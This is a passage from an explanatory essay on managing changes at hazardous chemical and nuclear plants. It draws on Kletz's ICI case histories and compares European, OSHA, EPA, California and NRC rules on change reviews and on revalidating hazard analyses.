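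This case shows that people can check each change conscientiously and still end up with an out-of-date analysis, but a single plant can't show how often this happens. Kletz does not report how many relief valves the plant had or how many problems the start-up team caught. Twelve faults among 30 valves would be a much higher rate than twelve among 600. He may also have chosen the case because it was striking. A plant's first year is unusual too, because staff make many changes and see for the first time how the equipment behaves.

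Relief problems seem to be common. Berwanger, Kreder and Lee (1999), in *Pressure-Relief Systems*, used a contractor's audits to estimate that nearly half of the equipment in the oil, gas and chemical industries lacked adequate protection against overpressure. Hazard analyses at the same sites had missed the vast majority of the faults. However, these figures do not separate mistakes in the original design from the effects of later changes, so they give little indication of how quickly a sound review becomes outdated.

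### When people skip the procedure

Kletz named four situations in which people would be tempted to skip or shorten the checks. One is the start-up of a new plant, when everybody wants to get it running. At one plant, someone put a temporary filter in the pipe leading to a compressor. A trip was meant to stop the compressor if the pressure in that pipe fell too low, but the filter was installed between the trip and the compressor. When the filter blocked, the compressor created a vacuum on its side of the filter while the trip was still measuring the pressure on the other side. Air leaked in and caused a reaction downstream, and the resulting fire did more than £100,000 of damage.

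For start-ups, ICI used a "modifications man", who checked every modification and was not under the same pressures as the start-up team. ICI's *Safety Newsletter No 65*, from June 1974, reported that many projects had used one successfully. Kletz thought a member of the design team would often be well qualified, because he would know the reasons for the existing design. If a change had to be made at night, the modifications man checked it the next morning. This was practical, but it meant the plant could run for hours with an unchecked change, and the compressor fire could have started in that time.

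Cheap modifications escape review because nobody needs permission to spend the money. One storage tank had a 6-inch vent, but somebody had blanked it off and used a 3-inch opening instead. The product solidified below about 100 °C and the new vent was unheated, so it could block. It was blocked when operators blew compressed air at about 5 bar through the inlet line, as they normally did before filling. The tank's design pressure was only about a third of a bar, and the air blew its end off, killing two men. Kletz (1979), in *The Symbol of the Year*, dates the accident to 1968 and explains that whoever changed the vent had not realised that it served as a relief valve. For this reason Kletz, in *Safety Newsletter Number 48*, wanted each works to list its open vents in the relief valve register. For cheap jobs generally, he suggested printing a question on the permit to work about whether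 the job was a modification and, if so, whether anyone had authorised it.

ICI's rule was to put the plant back after a repair exactly as it had been unless someone had authorised a modification. People are tempted to put it back in a slightly better or simpler form. One works had supplied air to breathing masks for 30 years through a branch from the top of its compressed-air main. When fitters renewed the main, they attached the branch to the bottom, where water collects. One day a slug of water ran into the branch, filled the vessel that was meant to catch it and reached a man wearing a mask inside a tank. He managed to signal for help and was unhurt. Everybody had forgotten why the branch was on top. Like the weak pump in the HAZOP row, its position was a safeguard that looked like an ordinary detail of the equipment.

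People are tempted to take less care over temporary changes because they will not be there for long. At one plant, staff replaced a heat exchanger with an unsupported 20-inch pipe. The exchanger had been holding up the pipework on either side, and without it a bellows would be exposed to a sideways force it could not withstand, much as at Flixborough. The plant engineer had not consulted piping specialists because the new pipe was straight. A senior engineer happened to question the design a few days before start-up, and staff then added a support. Kletz thought it best to avoid the word "temporary" altogether.

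### A bypass that took nine days

ICI had shown in 1972 that it could handle a temporary pipe properly. ICI's *Safety Newsletter No. 72* describes how, one Sunday morning, staff saw vapour coming from a large vessel that separated catalyst dust from flammable gas. They shut the plant down at once and found a hole about three-eighths of an inch long. They examined the whole vessel and the surrounding pipework, and found severe erosion in the vessel but none in the pipes. At a meeting on the Wednesday, ICI decided to replace the vessel with a temporary bypass, 36 inches in diameter with two bends. Engineers designed the pipe and its supports that day, finishing at 10 pm. Workshops had built and installed it by the next Sunday, and the plant was fully back on line on the Tuesday.

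This took nine days. Nypro's staff took about four and a half, but skipped the proper design and the inspection. ICI's engineers did the design work in a day, so it accounts for little of the difference. They spent most of the time examining the equipment and making the pipe.

The comparison is slightly too favourable to ICI. Its gas was at only about 0.7 bar, less than a tenth of the pressure at Flixborough, although it was much hotter. ICI also had a drawing office, while Nypro's post of works engineer was vacant. The 1972 job came three years before the new procedure, so its success supports using qualified designers and inspecting related equipment but doesn't show that the form works.

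The part of the new system most relevant to this case was a separate code for piping, which required drawing-office staff to check any modification to a pipe 3 inches or wider that carried hazardous material. This would have caught the Flixborough bypass, and probably the straight pipe that replaced the exchanger, because the requirement depended on the pipe's size and contents rather than on an engineer recognising that the job was difficult and asking for help.

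### Fewer modifications, or fewer forms

The checks take time, and Kletz suggested that ICI could make fewer modifications instead of hiring more staff. ICI was known for altering its plants more than its competitors did, and people joked that its initials stood for "I've Changed It". Before starting the form, staff had to ask whether a modification was necessary, whether it was worth the cost and what they could do instead. In Kletz's experience, the procedure led to fewer and better modifications.

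This is plausible, but Kletz gave no figures. Fewer changes are not always better, since some of the abandoned ones might have made the plant safer, and Kletz said that a company unwilling to modify its plants could not survive in changing markets. A fall in the number of forms could also mean that people had stopped filling them in. He expected any such system to lapse unless managers checked periodically that it was working, and he wanted staff to mark every modification on the plant's diagrams. After some of the earlier incidents, nobody could find out who had made the change or when, and all four shifts appeared to be innocent.

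Even willing staff could miss a modification if it looked like an ordinary repair. ICI's *Safety Newsletter No. 100* (June 1977) describes a repair to a vent line at Wilton. The fitters needed a straight-through cock, a simple valve, but none was available, so they used a right-angled one. The next time someone opened the vent, the escaping gas pushed the pipe sideways and it whipped round. Nobody was hurt. According to the newsletter, the change was so slight that many people might not have thought of putting it through the procedure.

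## Rules for reviewing each change, from the 1980s to 2026

ICI's procedure was a company rule, so a manager who ignored it broke no law. Over the next two decades, Europe and the United States made change reviews compulsory at sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. Lawmakers and regulators had to define which changes require a review, and they chose quite different tests.

### "Significant repercussions" in Europe

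In 1982, the European Economic Community adopted its first directive on major industrial accidents, commonly called the Seveso Directive after the Italian town that a dioxin release contaminated in 1976. Flixborough was another of the accidents that prompted it, according to OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the explanation that the American regulator published with its own rule. The directive required a manufacturer planning a modification that could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards to revise its safety measures and, if necessary, inform the authorities in advance.

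A 1984 British law required operators of the most hazardous sites to write a safety report describing the major accidents that could happen and how the operator prevents them. Operators could not then make a modification that might materially affect the report until they had written a further report.

A second Seveso directive followed in 1996, and Britain implemented it through the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999, known as COMAH. These introduced a test of "significant repercussions" for proposed changes to an installation, a process, or the nature or quantity of the dangerous substances on site. If a change could have such repercussions for preventing major accidents or limiting their effects, the operator had to review the safety report before making the change, and revise the report where necessary. The third directive, from 2012, refers instead to "significant consequences"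 and adds changes in a substance's physical form. Britain's current regulations, from 2015, still require the operator to act before making the change.

Operators must also run a safety management system that includes procedures for planning modifications. They must therefore plan every modification, but they need to reopen the safety report only for significant ones.

The word "could" means that an operator must act on a possible effect before anyone has shown it to be real. "Significant" is vaguer. Suppose the vessel in the pump example holds two tonnes of solvent on a site that stores 5,000 tonnes. One engineer might reasonably decide that a burst would not be significant for the site as a whole. Another might decide that it would be, because the vessel stands beside a much larger tank. But both would first have to know that the larger impeller endangers the vessel, and finding that out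 is most of the work of a review. The test is good for sorting changes whose effects people already understand, but much less useful for discovering effects they have missed.

A safety report can also stay accurate when a hazard analysis supporting it is out of date. The report covers a whole site, usually through a selection of representative accidents, and may not include the reason one vessel has no relief valve. An operator could correctly conclude that the report needs no revision even though a row in the HAZOP is now false.

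### How the American rule came about

The United States took longer to act. After the Bhopal disaster, OSHA investigated American producers and users of the chemical involved. It found that its standards dealt mainly with routine exposure and did not cover precautions to prevent a very large release. In August 1985 a release at Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people. OSHA then tried special inspections in a small part of the chemical industry and concluded that inspectors had to examine management systems as well as equipment. It proposed a new standard in July 1990.

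Four months later Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments, which ordered OSHA to issue a standard of this kind and listed 14 things that employers would have to do. The list included written procedures to manage changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and facilities. OSHA's final rule, published in February 1992, added changes to procedures, so a new way of starting up a plant counts as a change even if the equipment stays the same. Congress also called for a safety review before start-up of "all newly installed or modified equipment", but OSHA requires one for a modification only if it is significant enough to change the plant's recorded safety information.

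OSHA received more than 175 comments on the proposal, and hearings in Washington and Houston produced almost 4,000 pages of testimony. OSHA had asked specific questions about which sites to cover, how to do process hazard analyses, who should be on the teams, and how to treat training, contractors and critical equipment. Before the hearings, it added questions about a broader permit system and about combining quantities of different chemicals. None of these questions were about management of change, so OSHA probably did not expect it to be the most controversial part.

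OSHA paid particular attention to contractors. A contractor had been working near the source of the 1989 explosion at Phillips' chemical complex near Houston, and OSHA commissioned a study of contract work from the John Gray Institute at Lamar University. In September 1991, OSHA reopened the rulemaking record for comments on the study and received 37. The final rule requires employers to train contract workers in any change that affects their jobs.

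The choice that most affected change reviews was between detailed specifications and a performance standard, which sets an aim and lets the employer choose the method. In the report on its special inspections, OSHA had warned that specifications "tend to freeze technology" and might discourage employers from doing more than the minimum. Organization Resources Counselors, an industry consulting group, cited this warning when it recommended management controls to OSHA. A performance standard suits plants as different as refineries and explosives factories. It also requires employers to decide how thoroughly to review a change.

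### Replacement in kind

The OSHA standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to processes with more than a threshold quantity of certain chemicals, or with 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more of flammable gas or liquid. Employers must have written procedures for managing changes to the chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures of such a process, and to any facilities that affect it. This applies even to cheap, temporary or urgent changes. The only exemption is for a replacement in kind, which the standard defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification".

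Without this exemption, a plant would have to review every new gasket and light bulb. An identical valve from the same manufacturer clearly qualifies, but a separate part of the standard still requires employers to make sure that spare parts are suitable and that equipment is installed correctly.

Unless the replacement part is identical, the exemption depends on how complete the specification is. If the specification for the vent line at Wilton had listed only the size, material and pressure rating, the right-angled cock would have satisfied it. On an old plant the specification may be lost, and then nobody can show that a replacement meets it. OSHA allows employers to reconstruct missing technical information during the process hazard analysis, but a fitter who needs a valve the same night can't wait for the analysis.

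Specifications also tend to state the minimum performance required of equipment, even though a safeguard may depend on an upper limit. Suppose the original order for the pump called for a flow of at least 40 cubic metres an hour at 6 bar (invented figures). A pump that reaches 8 bar with its outlet closed could meet this specification, and so could one that reaches 11 bar. The buyer set no upper limit because too much pressure was not a problem for the pump's own job. The vessel needed that limit, but it was recorded only in the hazard analysis. An engineer could therefore fit the stronger pump in good faith as a replacement in kind, without a review. Companies can prevent this by adding to the specification every property that the hazard analysis relies on.

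### From the proposal to the restart

Unless a change is a replacement in kind, the employer's procedure must ensure that five matters are addressed before the change is made. Good entries for the larger impeller might look like this.

| Matter to address | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Technical basis for the change | Production needs about 17% more flow, which a 235 mm impeller will provide |
| Impact of the change on safety and health | Pressure with the outlet closed rises from 8 to 11 bar; the vessel's rating is 10 bar and it has no relief valve |
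| Modifications to operating procedures | New flow limits, and instructions for a closed outlet valve |
| Necessary time period for the change | Permanent |
| Authorisation requirements | The plant manager and an engineer responsible for pressure systems |

An engineer who considered only the pump might write in the second row that the casing and motor can withstand the higher load. The entry would be true and the form complete. The standard requires the employer to address the impact but gives no method for finding it and has no equivalent of ICI's 18 questions. It also leaves the employer to decide who may authorise a change, whereas ICI named a competent manager and a competent engineer.

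The time period is included mainly because of temporary changes. Non-binding guidance in an appendix to the standard warns that these have caused a number of catastrophes. It advises employers to set a time limit, monitor it, and make sure staff return the plant to its original condition afterwards.

Before the process or the affected part restarts, the employer must inform and train the process operators, along with maintenance and contract workers whose tasks the change affects. If the change alters the operating procedures or the process safety information, the employer must update those too. Process safety information is the written record of the chemicals, technology and equipment, including the safe limits for temperature, pressure and flow, the materials of construction, and the design basis of the relief system.

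The last step is the pre-startup safety review, a check that new or modified equipment is ready to run. Employers must confirm that:

- the construction and equipment match the design specifications;
- adequate safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place;
- the change has met the management-of-change requirements;
- everyone who operates the process has completed training.

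This review could have helped at Flixborough, where no engineer had drawn up a specification for the bypass. A reviewer would have had nothing to compare the bypass with, and that alone might have stopped the restart. The review gives much less protection in the impeller case, because the reviewer would find the 235 mm impeller that the order called for, correctly installed.

A modification requires a pre-startup review only if it changes the process safety information. The larger impeller does change it, because the design basis for having no relief valve was a pump limited to 8 bar. But someone who has overlooked the vessel will also think the relief system's design basis is unchanged and conclude that no review is needed, so one oversight can defeat both checks. The reviews can fail even when people hold them, as they did before the 2013 explosion at Williams' plant in Geismar, Louisiana,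 where staff had added valves that could cut a heat exchanger off from its relief valve.

OSHA also requires periodic checks of the kind Kletz had wanted. Employers must audit their compliance with the whole standard at least every three years, correct any deficiencies and keep the two latest reports.

### When a change requires a new hazard analysis

The management-of-change paragraph requires employers to update the process safety information and the operating procedures, but it does not mention the process hazard analysis. Employers must consider the "impact of change on safety and health", but the paragraph does not state when that requires a HAZOP, a checklist or a conversation between two engineers. It also does not require anyone to find and correct the rows of the old analysis that the change has made false, so they may stay false until the five-yearly revalidation.

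The gap is more obvious in the pre-startup paragraph, which requires the employer to confirm, before a new facility starts up, that a team has performed a process hazard analysis and that its recommendations have been resolved or implemented. For a modified facility, the employer need only have followed the change procedure. OSHA defines a facility as the buildings, containers or equipment that contain a process. A company that adds a reactor to an existing unit could argue that it has built a new facility or that it has modified an old one, and only a new one clearly needs a full analysis before start-up.

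Where the effect of a change is minor and well understood, OSHA's appendix suggests that an authorised person could review a checklist and tell the people affected. For a more complex or significant design change, it suggests a hazard evaluation with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. This is sensible, but it has the same weakness as the European test, because the engineer who overlooks the vessel will believe that the effect of a larger impeller is minor and well understood.

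There is a reasonable case for leaving the method open, because requiring a HAZOP for every change would waste a great deal of time, and a list of the changes that need one would omit some that mattered. OSHA could still have required the reviewer to look up the existing analysis of the equipment and record which entries depend on it. For the impeller, that might take an hour, and the engineer would find the row about the vessel if the original team had written it down.

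The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had a parallel rule since 1996, which protects the public and the environment around a site as well as its workers. It sorts processes into three programmes. Program 1 has minimal requirements and is for processes that have had no recent accident with effects off site and whose worst-case release would not reach places such as schools or hospitals. Program 3 covers processes in certain industries and those already subject to OSHA's standard, and Program 2 covers everything else. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) describes the Program 3 requirements as "fundamentally identical" to OSHA's. The section on management of change, 40 CFR 68.75, repeats the five matters almost word for word, so it has the same gap.

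Program 2 is for simpler processes, often at smaller businesses, and has no management-of-change or pre-startup requirement. But its section on hazard reviews, 40 CFR 68.50, requires the operator to conduct a review whenever a "major change" occurs and to resolve every issue before starting the changed process. Program 2 is therefore clearer than the stricter program about when a change requires a new hazard review, although businesses have to work out for themselves what "major" means.

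Elsewhere in the same rule, 40 CFR 68.190 gives companies six months after a change that "requires a revised PHA or hazard review" to update the risk management plan they file with EPA. EPA evidently assumed that some changes in Program 3 would require a revised process hazard analysis (PHA), but the section on changes does not identify them.

California went further for its oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. Its process safety rule, which took effect in October 2017, defines a "major change" to include new processes, new process equipment, new highly hazardous materials, operation outside the established safe limits, and any alteration that introduces a hazard or worsens an existing one. Before making a major change, a refinery must consider how corrosion and similar mechanisms could damage the equipment. It must also analyse whether it could remove the hazard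 instead of adding another alarm or procedure. The first parts of the definition are easy to apply because anyone can see that a material is new. The part about worsening a hazard would cover the impeller, but again only if someone had noticed the vessel.

### Eight criteria for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a more explicit test, in 10 CFR 50.59, for when the owner of a nuclear power plant may change the plant without the NRC's prior approval. The owner compares the proposed change with the plant's final safety analysis report, which the owner must keep up to date.

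The owner first screens the change. It needs further evaluation only if it affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. The owner then applies eight criteria, and if the change meets any of them, or would alter the plant's technical specifications, the owner must apply for a licence amendment. In the form that the NRC adopted in 1999, the criteria are whether the change would:

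1. more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident already evaluated in the report;
2. more than minimally increase the likelihood of a malfunction of equipment important to safety;
3. more than minimally increase the consequences of an accident already evaluated;
4. more than minimally increase the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident;
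6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any already evaluated;
7. cause the plant to exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report describes.

The word "minimal" was the main reform. Under the earlier version, an owner needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", and on a literal reading that included increases far too small to matter. Industry guidance known as NEI 96-07 puts a number on "minimal" for radiation doses. An increase qualifies if it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated dose and the regulatory limit, and if the new dose also stays within the value that NRC reviewers use for that accident. If the calculated dose is 5 rem and the limit is 25 rem, the allowance is

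10% × (25 − 5) = 2 rem.

This criterion would require approval for a change that raises the dose to 8 rem, but not for one that raises it to 6.5 rem.

The sixth criterion would be the most useful for the impeller. Suppose the same pump and vessel were in a nuclear plant, where both are important to safety. According to the safety report, if the outlet valve closes by mistake, the pressure rises to 8 bar and the vessel survives. With the larger impeller, the same malfunction raises the pressure to 11 bar and could burst the vessel, which is a different result. The engineer does not need to decide whether this is "significant". The criterion works only if the engineer follows the effects of the change as far as the vessel, but having to compare the change with a written analysis makes that more likely.

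A chemical company could not copy all eight criteria unchanged. Four depend on estimates of frequency, likelihood or consequences, which many HAZOPs do not contain, and the dose allowance needs a legal limit to measure against. The test also determines who must approve a change, and a plant owner must assess safety whatever the result. But a company could apply the fifth and sixth criteria with an ordinary HAZOP, by asking whether a change creates a deviation the team did not consider or worsens the result of one it did consider.

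Comparing a change with a safety report also fails if the plant no longer matches the report. In the mid-1990s the NRC found that staff at the Millstone plant in Connecticut had routinely moved the entire reactor core into the storage pool during refuelling, although the safety analysis assumed they would normally move about a third. Nobody had put this practice through the change process in time. The discovery led the NRC to examine more closely how all plants used 10 CFR 50.59.

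### When the change is a person leaving

Most of these rules concern equipment and substances, and might not have covered the vacant post at Nypro. OSHA's list includes chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but not people. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, recommended that OSHA require reviews of mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts that could affect process safety.

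OSHA responded in 2009 with a memorandum telling its regional offices that the existing rule already covers an organisational change if it leads to a change in something on the list. Cutting a shift from five operators to four, for example, would need a review if the remaining four had to follow different procedures. In 2013 OSHA asked the public whether it should make the duty explicit, but the standard still does not mention organisational change. Under the memorandum's approach, a company whose only experienced mechanical engineer resigns can say, as Nypro could have in early 1974, that its chemicals, equipment and written procedures have not changed.

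Other regulators explicitly cover changes to staff and organisation. The federal rule for offshore oil and gas, 30 CFR 250.1912, requires a company's procedure to cover personnel changes, among others. Britain's nuclear site licences require the operator to control any change to its organisation or resources that may affect safety, and to classify such changes by their importance. Under COMAH, a change to the safety management system can require a review of the safety report if its repercussions could be significant. HSE has also published advice on assessing organisational changes at major-hazard sites.

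California's refinery rule has the most precise test. A team must assess the change before the employer reduces staffing, lowers employees' classification levels, changes shift lengths or increases employees' responsibilities by 15% or more. The rule covers changes lasting more than 90 days in operations, engineering, maintenance, health and safety, and emergency response. The team records what it considered and found, and the refinery manager or a delegate certifies the assessment.

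A numerical limit makes the duty easier to enforce, but this one might not have helped Nypro. The works engineer left early in 1974, and his colleagues decided to build the bypass on 28 March, at most 86 days later. A company that honestly expected to fill the post within three months would not have had to assess the vacancy before that decision. The rule also suits planned reductions better than resignations, which managers may hear about only a few weeks ahead. The Court suggested special care over decisions that the holder of a vacant post would normally make, and this would have applied from the first day of the vacancy.

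### Three changes under five sets of rules

Suppose a site replaces one valve with an identical one, replaces another with a valve of a different alloy, and loses the engineer who covers the night shift. The table shows how much the wording of the rules matters in these three cases, assuming that each set of rules applies to the site.

| Rules | Identical valve | Valve of another alloy | Loss of the night-shift engineer |
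|---|---|---|---|
| COMAH | Site's own procedure; no review of the safety report | Site's own procedure; review the report first if repercussions could be significant | Assess under the safety management system; review the report if repercussions could be significant |
| OSHA, and EPA Program 3 | Exempt as a replacement in kind | Review, unless the specification allows both alloys | No review unless procedures, equipment or another listed item changes |
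| EPA Program 2 | No review | Hazard review only if this is a "major change" | Probably no review |
| California refineries | Exempt as a replacement in kind | Review; further analysis if it creates or worsens a hazard | Assessment before a planned reduction of more than 90 days |
| 10 CFR 50.59 | No further evaluation | Screen for effects on a design function, then apply the eight criteria if there are any | Usually outside this test; separate staffing requirements apply |

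A replacement valve in a different alloy needs a review even if it looks better than the original, because the safe choice depends on what flows through it. Hot water containing chlorides can crack common stainless steels under stress, while it might only corrode carbon steel slowly. A buyer might still regard a stainless-steel valve as an upgrade from carbon steel because it costs more and resists rust. Under all the rules except Program 2, somebody would probably notice this change, as long as the specification names the material.

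The rules differ most on the loss of the engineer. A nuclear plant would be the best protected, and by a simpler means than a change review. Since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC has expected American plants to have engineering expertise available on every shift, and their licences generally set minimum crews. The plant therefore has to find a substitute and doesn't need to assess what the loss might do. A chemical company could set similar rules in advance for a few critical posts, for example that nobody may modify a pressure system while the mechanical engineer's post is vacant.

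### EPA's rules in late 2026

EPA has been rewriting its accident-prevention rule for almost a decade. It issued new requirements in 2017, but most of them never took effect, and it withdrew or weakened many in 2019. In 2024 it restored much of what it had removed. EPA's *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule* lists the main additions, including studies of safer technologies, outside audits and deeper investigations after accidents, and more attention to natural hazards. Industry groups petitioned against the rule in May 2024. EPA rejected the petition that December, but in March 2025, under a new administration, it announced that it would reconsider the rule.

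The agency published its proposal on 24 February 2026 and, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*, accepted comments until 11 May. The law firm Spencer Fane wrote on 7 August, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), that it expected a final rule later in the year. None appears to have been issued by early December, so the 2024 rule remains the law. Companies have until 10 May 2027 to comply with many of its main provisions.

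Neither the 2024 additions nor the 2026 proposal changes the pre-startup review or the five matters to address before a modification. They are more relevant to analyses that new knowledge has made outdated. Under the 2024 rule, a team doing a process hazard analysis must look for gaps between the engineering codes the company followed when it built the process and the latest versions of those codes. Codes often change because engineers have learned something from an accident, so this comparison is a practical way to find out that an old assumption was wrong. The 2026 proposal would delete the requirement.

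EPA's proposal would also limit the study of safer technologies to new processes, so an old plant would not have to consider an alternative that became available after construction. The 2024 rule requires an outside audit after one accident. EPA now proposes either to abolish these audits immediately or to require them only after two accidents within five years and end them after a decade. The deeper accident investigations would remain.

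EPA estimates that the proposal would save companies about $235 million to $240 million a year, around 70% of it from no longer having to put in place the safer technologies that the studies identify. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) summarises the agency's argument that some burdens are unnecessary where no specific data show that the current rule has reduced accidents or would do so. The cost is a fair objection, but the lack of data on past results is weak evidence against provisions that companies do not have to follow until May 2027.

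## When the whole analysis must be redone: intervals, accumulated changes and failed assumptions

Reviewing changes one at a time can fail even if every reviewer reasons correctly. In the pump example, suppose an engineer fits a slightly larger impeller that raises the dead-head pressure from 8 to 9.5 bar. The vessel's rating is 10 bar, so the reviewer approves the change. Two years later another engineer switches to a solvent that is 10% denser, which multiplies the pump's pressure by 1.1. The second reviewer looks up the hazard analysis, finds the original figure of 8 bar, calculates a new pressure of 8.8 bar and approves this change too. The real pressure with the outlet closed is now

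9.5 bar × 1.1 ≈ 10.5 bar,

and the vessel has no relief valve. The second reviewer would have noticed if somebody had corrected the row after the first change.

### The five-year rule

OSHA guards against this sort of error mainly by requiring employers to revalidate the process hazard analysis every five years, counted from the completion of the initial analysis. The revalidation team must include people with expertise in engineering and operations, someone with experience of that process, and someone who knows the method of analysis. EPA has the same requirement for Program 3 in 40 CFR 68.67(f), and a revalidation done for OSHA satisfies it.

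The stated purpose, keeping the analysis consistent with the current process, is fairly narrow. An analysis could be consistent with the process and still be wrong because the original team overlooked a hazard that was there from the start.

When OSHA proposed the five-year interval in 1990, it reasoned that many processes run for a long time without changing, and that other parts of the standard, including management of change, would protect workers when a process did change. Most commenters supported the interval, but the oil company Pennzoil and the American Petroleum Institute did so on the condition that a team would not have to do a completely new analysis each time. The team could instead look at the old analysis and the changes since, then decide how much work to do.

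This reasoning is somewhat circular. OSHA was willing to wait five years because change reviews would protect people in the meantime, but one reason to revalidate is that change reviews miss things. OSHA gave no figures for how quickly an analysis goes out of date, and a plant that makes two changes a year has the same deadline as one that makes 200. OSHA was stricter about operating procedures, which employers must certify as current and accurate every year.

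### Updating or starting again

OSHA did not specify when a team must redo the whole analysis from scratch instead of updating it, which means revising only the parts that need it.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-funded body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), published a book on this choice in 2001 and replaced it with CCPS's *Guidelines for Revalidating a Process Hazard Analysis* (2023). The choice depends on three questions:

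- Have the requirements for the analysis changed significantly?
- Is the old analysis deficient?
- Have there been too many changes, or has operating experience revealed something significant?

CCPS has the company check the old analysis's method, inputs and scope, then look for faults such as too little detail, errors of logic and unrecorded hazards. The company also reviews operating experience through change records, incident reports, maintenance records and audits. It considers organisational changes that never went through management of change, which would include a vacancy like the one at Nypro. A team can redo one part of the analysis and update the rest.

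People also expect more from a hazard analysis than they used to. According to AIChE's *Project 283*, one aim of the new edition was to help teams find what old studies had left out, such as human factors and the siting of buildings. An old study may therefore need to be redone even if the plant has not changed.

The IChemE Safety Centre lists 11 questions for a company deciding between a full new HAZOP and a Delta HAZOP, a shorter review that concentrates on gradual change. The table shows the answers that most clearly favour a full HAZOP.

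| What the company finds | Why it favours starting again |
|---|---|
| The only earlier HAZOP dates from the design stage | That team had no operating experience to draw on |
| Serious actions from the last HAZOP are still open | The plant may lack protection that the team thought necessary |
| The last team lacked some of the right expertise | It may have missed serious hazards |
| The drawings do not match the plant | Changes may have escaped review |
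| There has been a significant incident or near miss | The last HAZOP may have had a weakness |
| A new owner tolerates less risk | The company may no longer accept what the last team accepted |

In a Delta HAZOP, people who know the unit well search records of alarms, equipment failures, near misses and extended temporary modifications for signs of gradual change. They do not use guide words. The Centre's checklist mentions that a different pump impeller may affect the sizing of safety valves, so the team has a good chance of catching the 10.5 bar problem if both changes are in the records.

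The argument for this shorter review is that repeated HAZOPs of the same unit find fewer and fewer medium and high risks. The Centre takes this from a 2019 paper by Paul Kenny of ExxonMobil, which sponsored the guidance. Fewer findings may well mean that earlier teams found and fixed most of the problems, but they could also mean that similar people are asking the same questions about the same drawings and missing the same problems.

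The Centre leaves the decision to engineering judgement. In its worked example, a water company is choosing how to review its chlorine dosing plant ten years after the last HAZOP. In about 10% of spot checks, operators find that the plant does not match the drawings. The differences are minor, such as missing drain points, and the example continues with a Delta HAZOP, which is reasonable if the differences really are minor. But either the drawings were wrong from the start or some changes were made without review, and the company should find out which before it relies on its change records.

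The same choice can arise with other hazard studies. *Revalidating a Hierarchy of Hazard Controls Analysis* (2023) points out that every five years California's refineries must also update and revalidate their analysis of whether they could remove hazards instead of adding safeguards.

### How changes add up

A plant that makes 40 changes a year will make 200 between revalidations. The number of possible pairs is

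200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900.

If each reviewer compares one change with the plant as the original team described it, nobody considers these pairs of changes. Most pairs do not matter, since a new valve in one building is unlikely to affect a pump in another. But if one pair in 5,000 interacts dangerously (an invented rate), the plant will have about four dangerous combinations, even though each approval may have been correct.

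The number of pairs of changes grows roughly with the square of the number of changes. With 400 changes there are 79,800 pairs, about four times as many as with 200. If the plant did a full study after every 100 changes, at most 4,950 unexamined pairs would build up between studies. This is a good reason to count changes as well as years when deciding when to revalidate.

A HAZOP team examines the vessel as it is now, with the new impeller and the new solvent, and asks what could cause more pressure. If the team has the current figures, this question covers the combined effect of every change to that part of the plant, so the team doesn't have to check the changes pair by pair.

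Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose that staff wrongly screen 2% of changes, letting through a change that should have had a proper review. Among 200 changes the expected number of errors is 200 × 0.02 = 4, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

The 2% is invented, and the calculation assumes that every change has the same chance of error and that errors are independent. Real errors probably cluster, because one engineer's misunderstanding can affect several similar jobs. If errors always came in groups of four, with a 2% chance for each of 50 groups, the expected number would still be four, but the chance of at least one would fall to about 64%. Even if better screening cut the error rate to a tenth, or 0.2%, the chance of at least one error among 200 independent decisions would still be about 33%.

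These figures suggest that a busy plant's hazard analysis is likely to contain errors after five years, even if the staff are careful. They are not accident probabilities. If a screening error leaves a change without a proper review, the change may still be harmless, or other safeguards may prevent an accident.

A team that updates an analysis usually works from the change records, but there may be no record of a change that an engineer mistook for a replacement in kind. The team can find such a change only by comparing the drawings and specifications with the equipment. A redo can also miss it if the team relies on drawings that nobody has corrected.

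### Checking the assumptions directly

Counting years or changes is an indirect way to estimate whether an analysis is still true. A company can also check the assumptions themselves, as Leveson proposes, using leading indicators. She defines these as warning signs that an assumption behind a system's safety has failed or is weakening. She is sceptical of the general indicators that companies use more often, such as the maintenance backlog. She notes that before NASA's Space Shuttle programme lost the shuttle Columbia, it was collecting 600 measurements a month, none of which helped to predict the loss.

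For each assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's life, engineers record how and when to check it and what the company will do if it is false. Leveson avoids estimating how likely each failure is, because such estimates are often wrong and people use them to dismiss hazards early.

Her main example is TCAS, the equipment that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers required it to work in traffic of up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 aircraft within a radius of 5 nautical miles. They assumed that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it in the following 20 years. Many of the calculations in TCAS depend on that assumption.

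Airlines could make the assumption about traffic density false just by adding flights, even if nobody proposed a change to TCAS. An aviation authority could therefore use peak density as an indicator, measuring it every year and having engineers recalculate the safety limits if it passes 0.25 (the threshold and schedule are invented). The assumption also covered only the period to about 2010, so somebody should have reviewed it by then even if traffic had not grown.

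The designers also made assumptions about people. If TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions, pilots were supposed to follow TCAS, and airlines were supposed to train them to do so. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. Leveson writes that the airline involved had not given this training for a long time, and that the control centre had for some time been operating at night with fewer controllers than it was supposed to have. Regular checks could have found both problems before the collision, although it is much easier to pick out the important assumptions after an accident.

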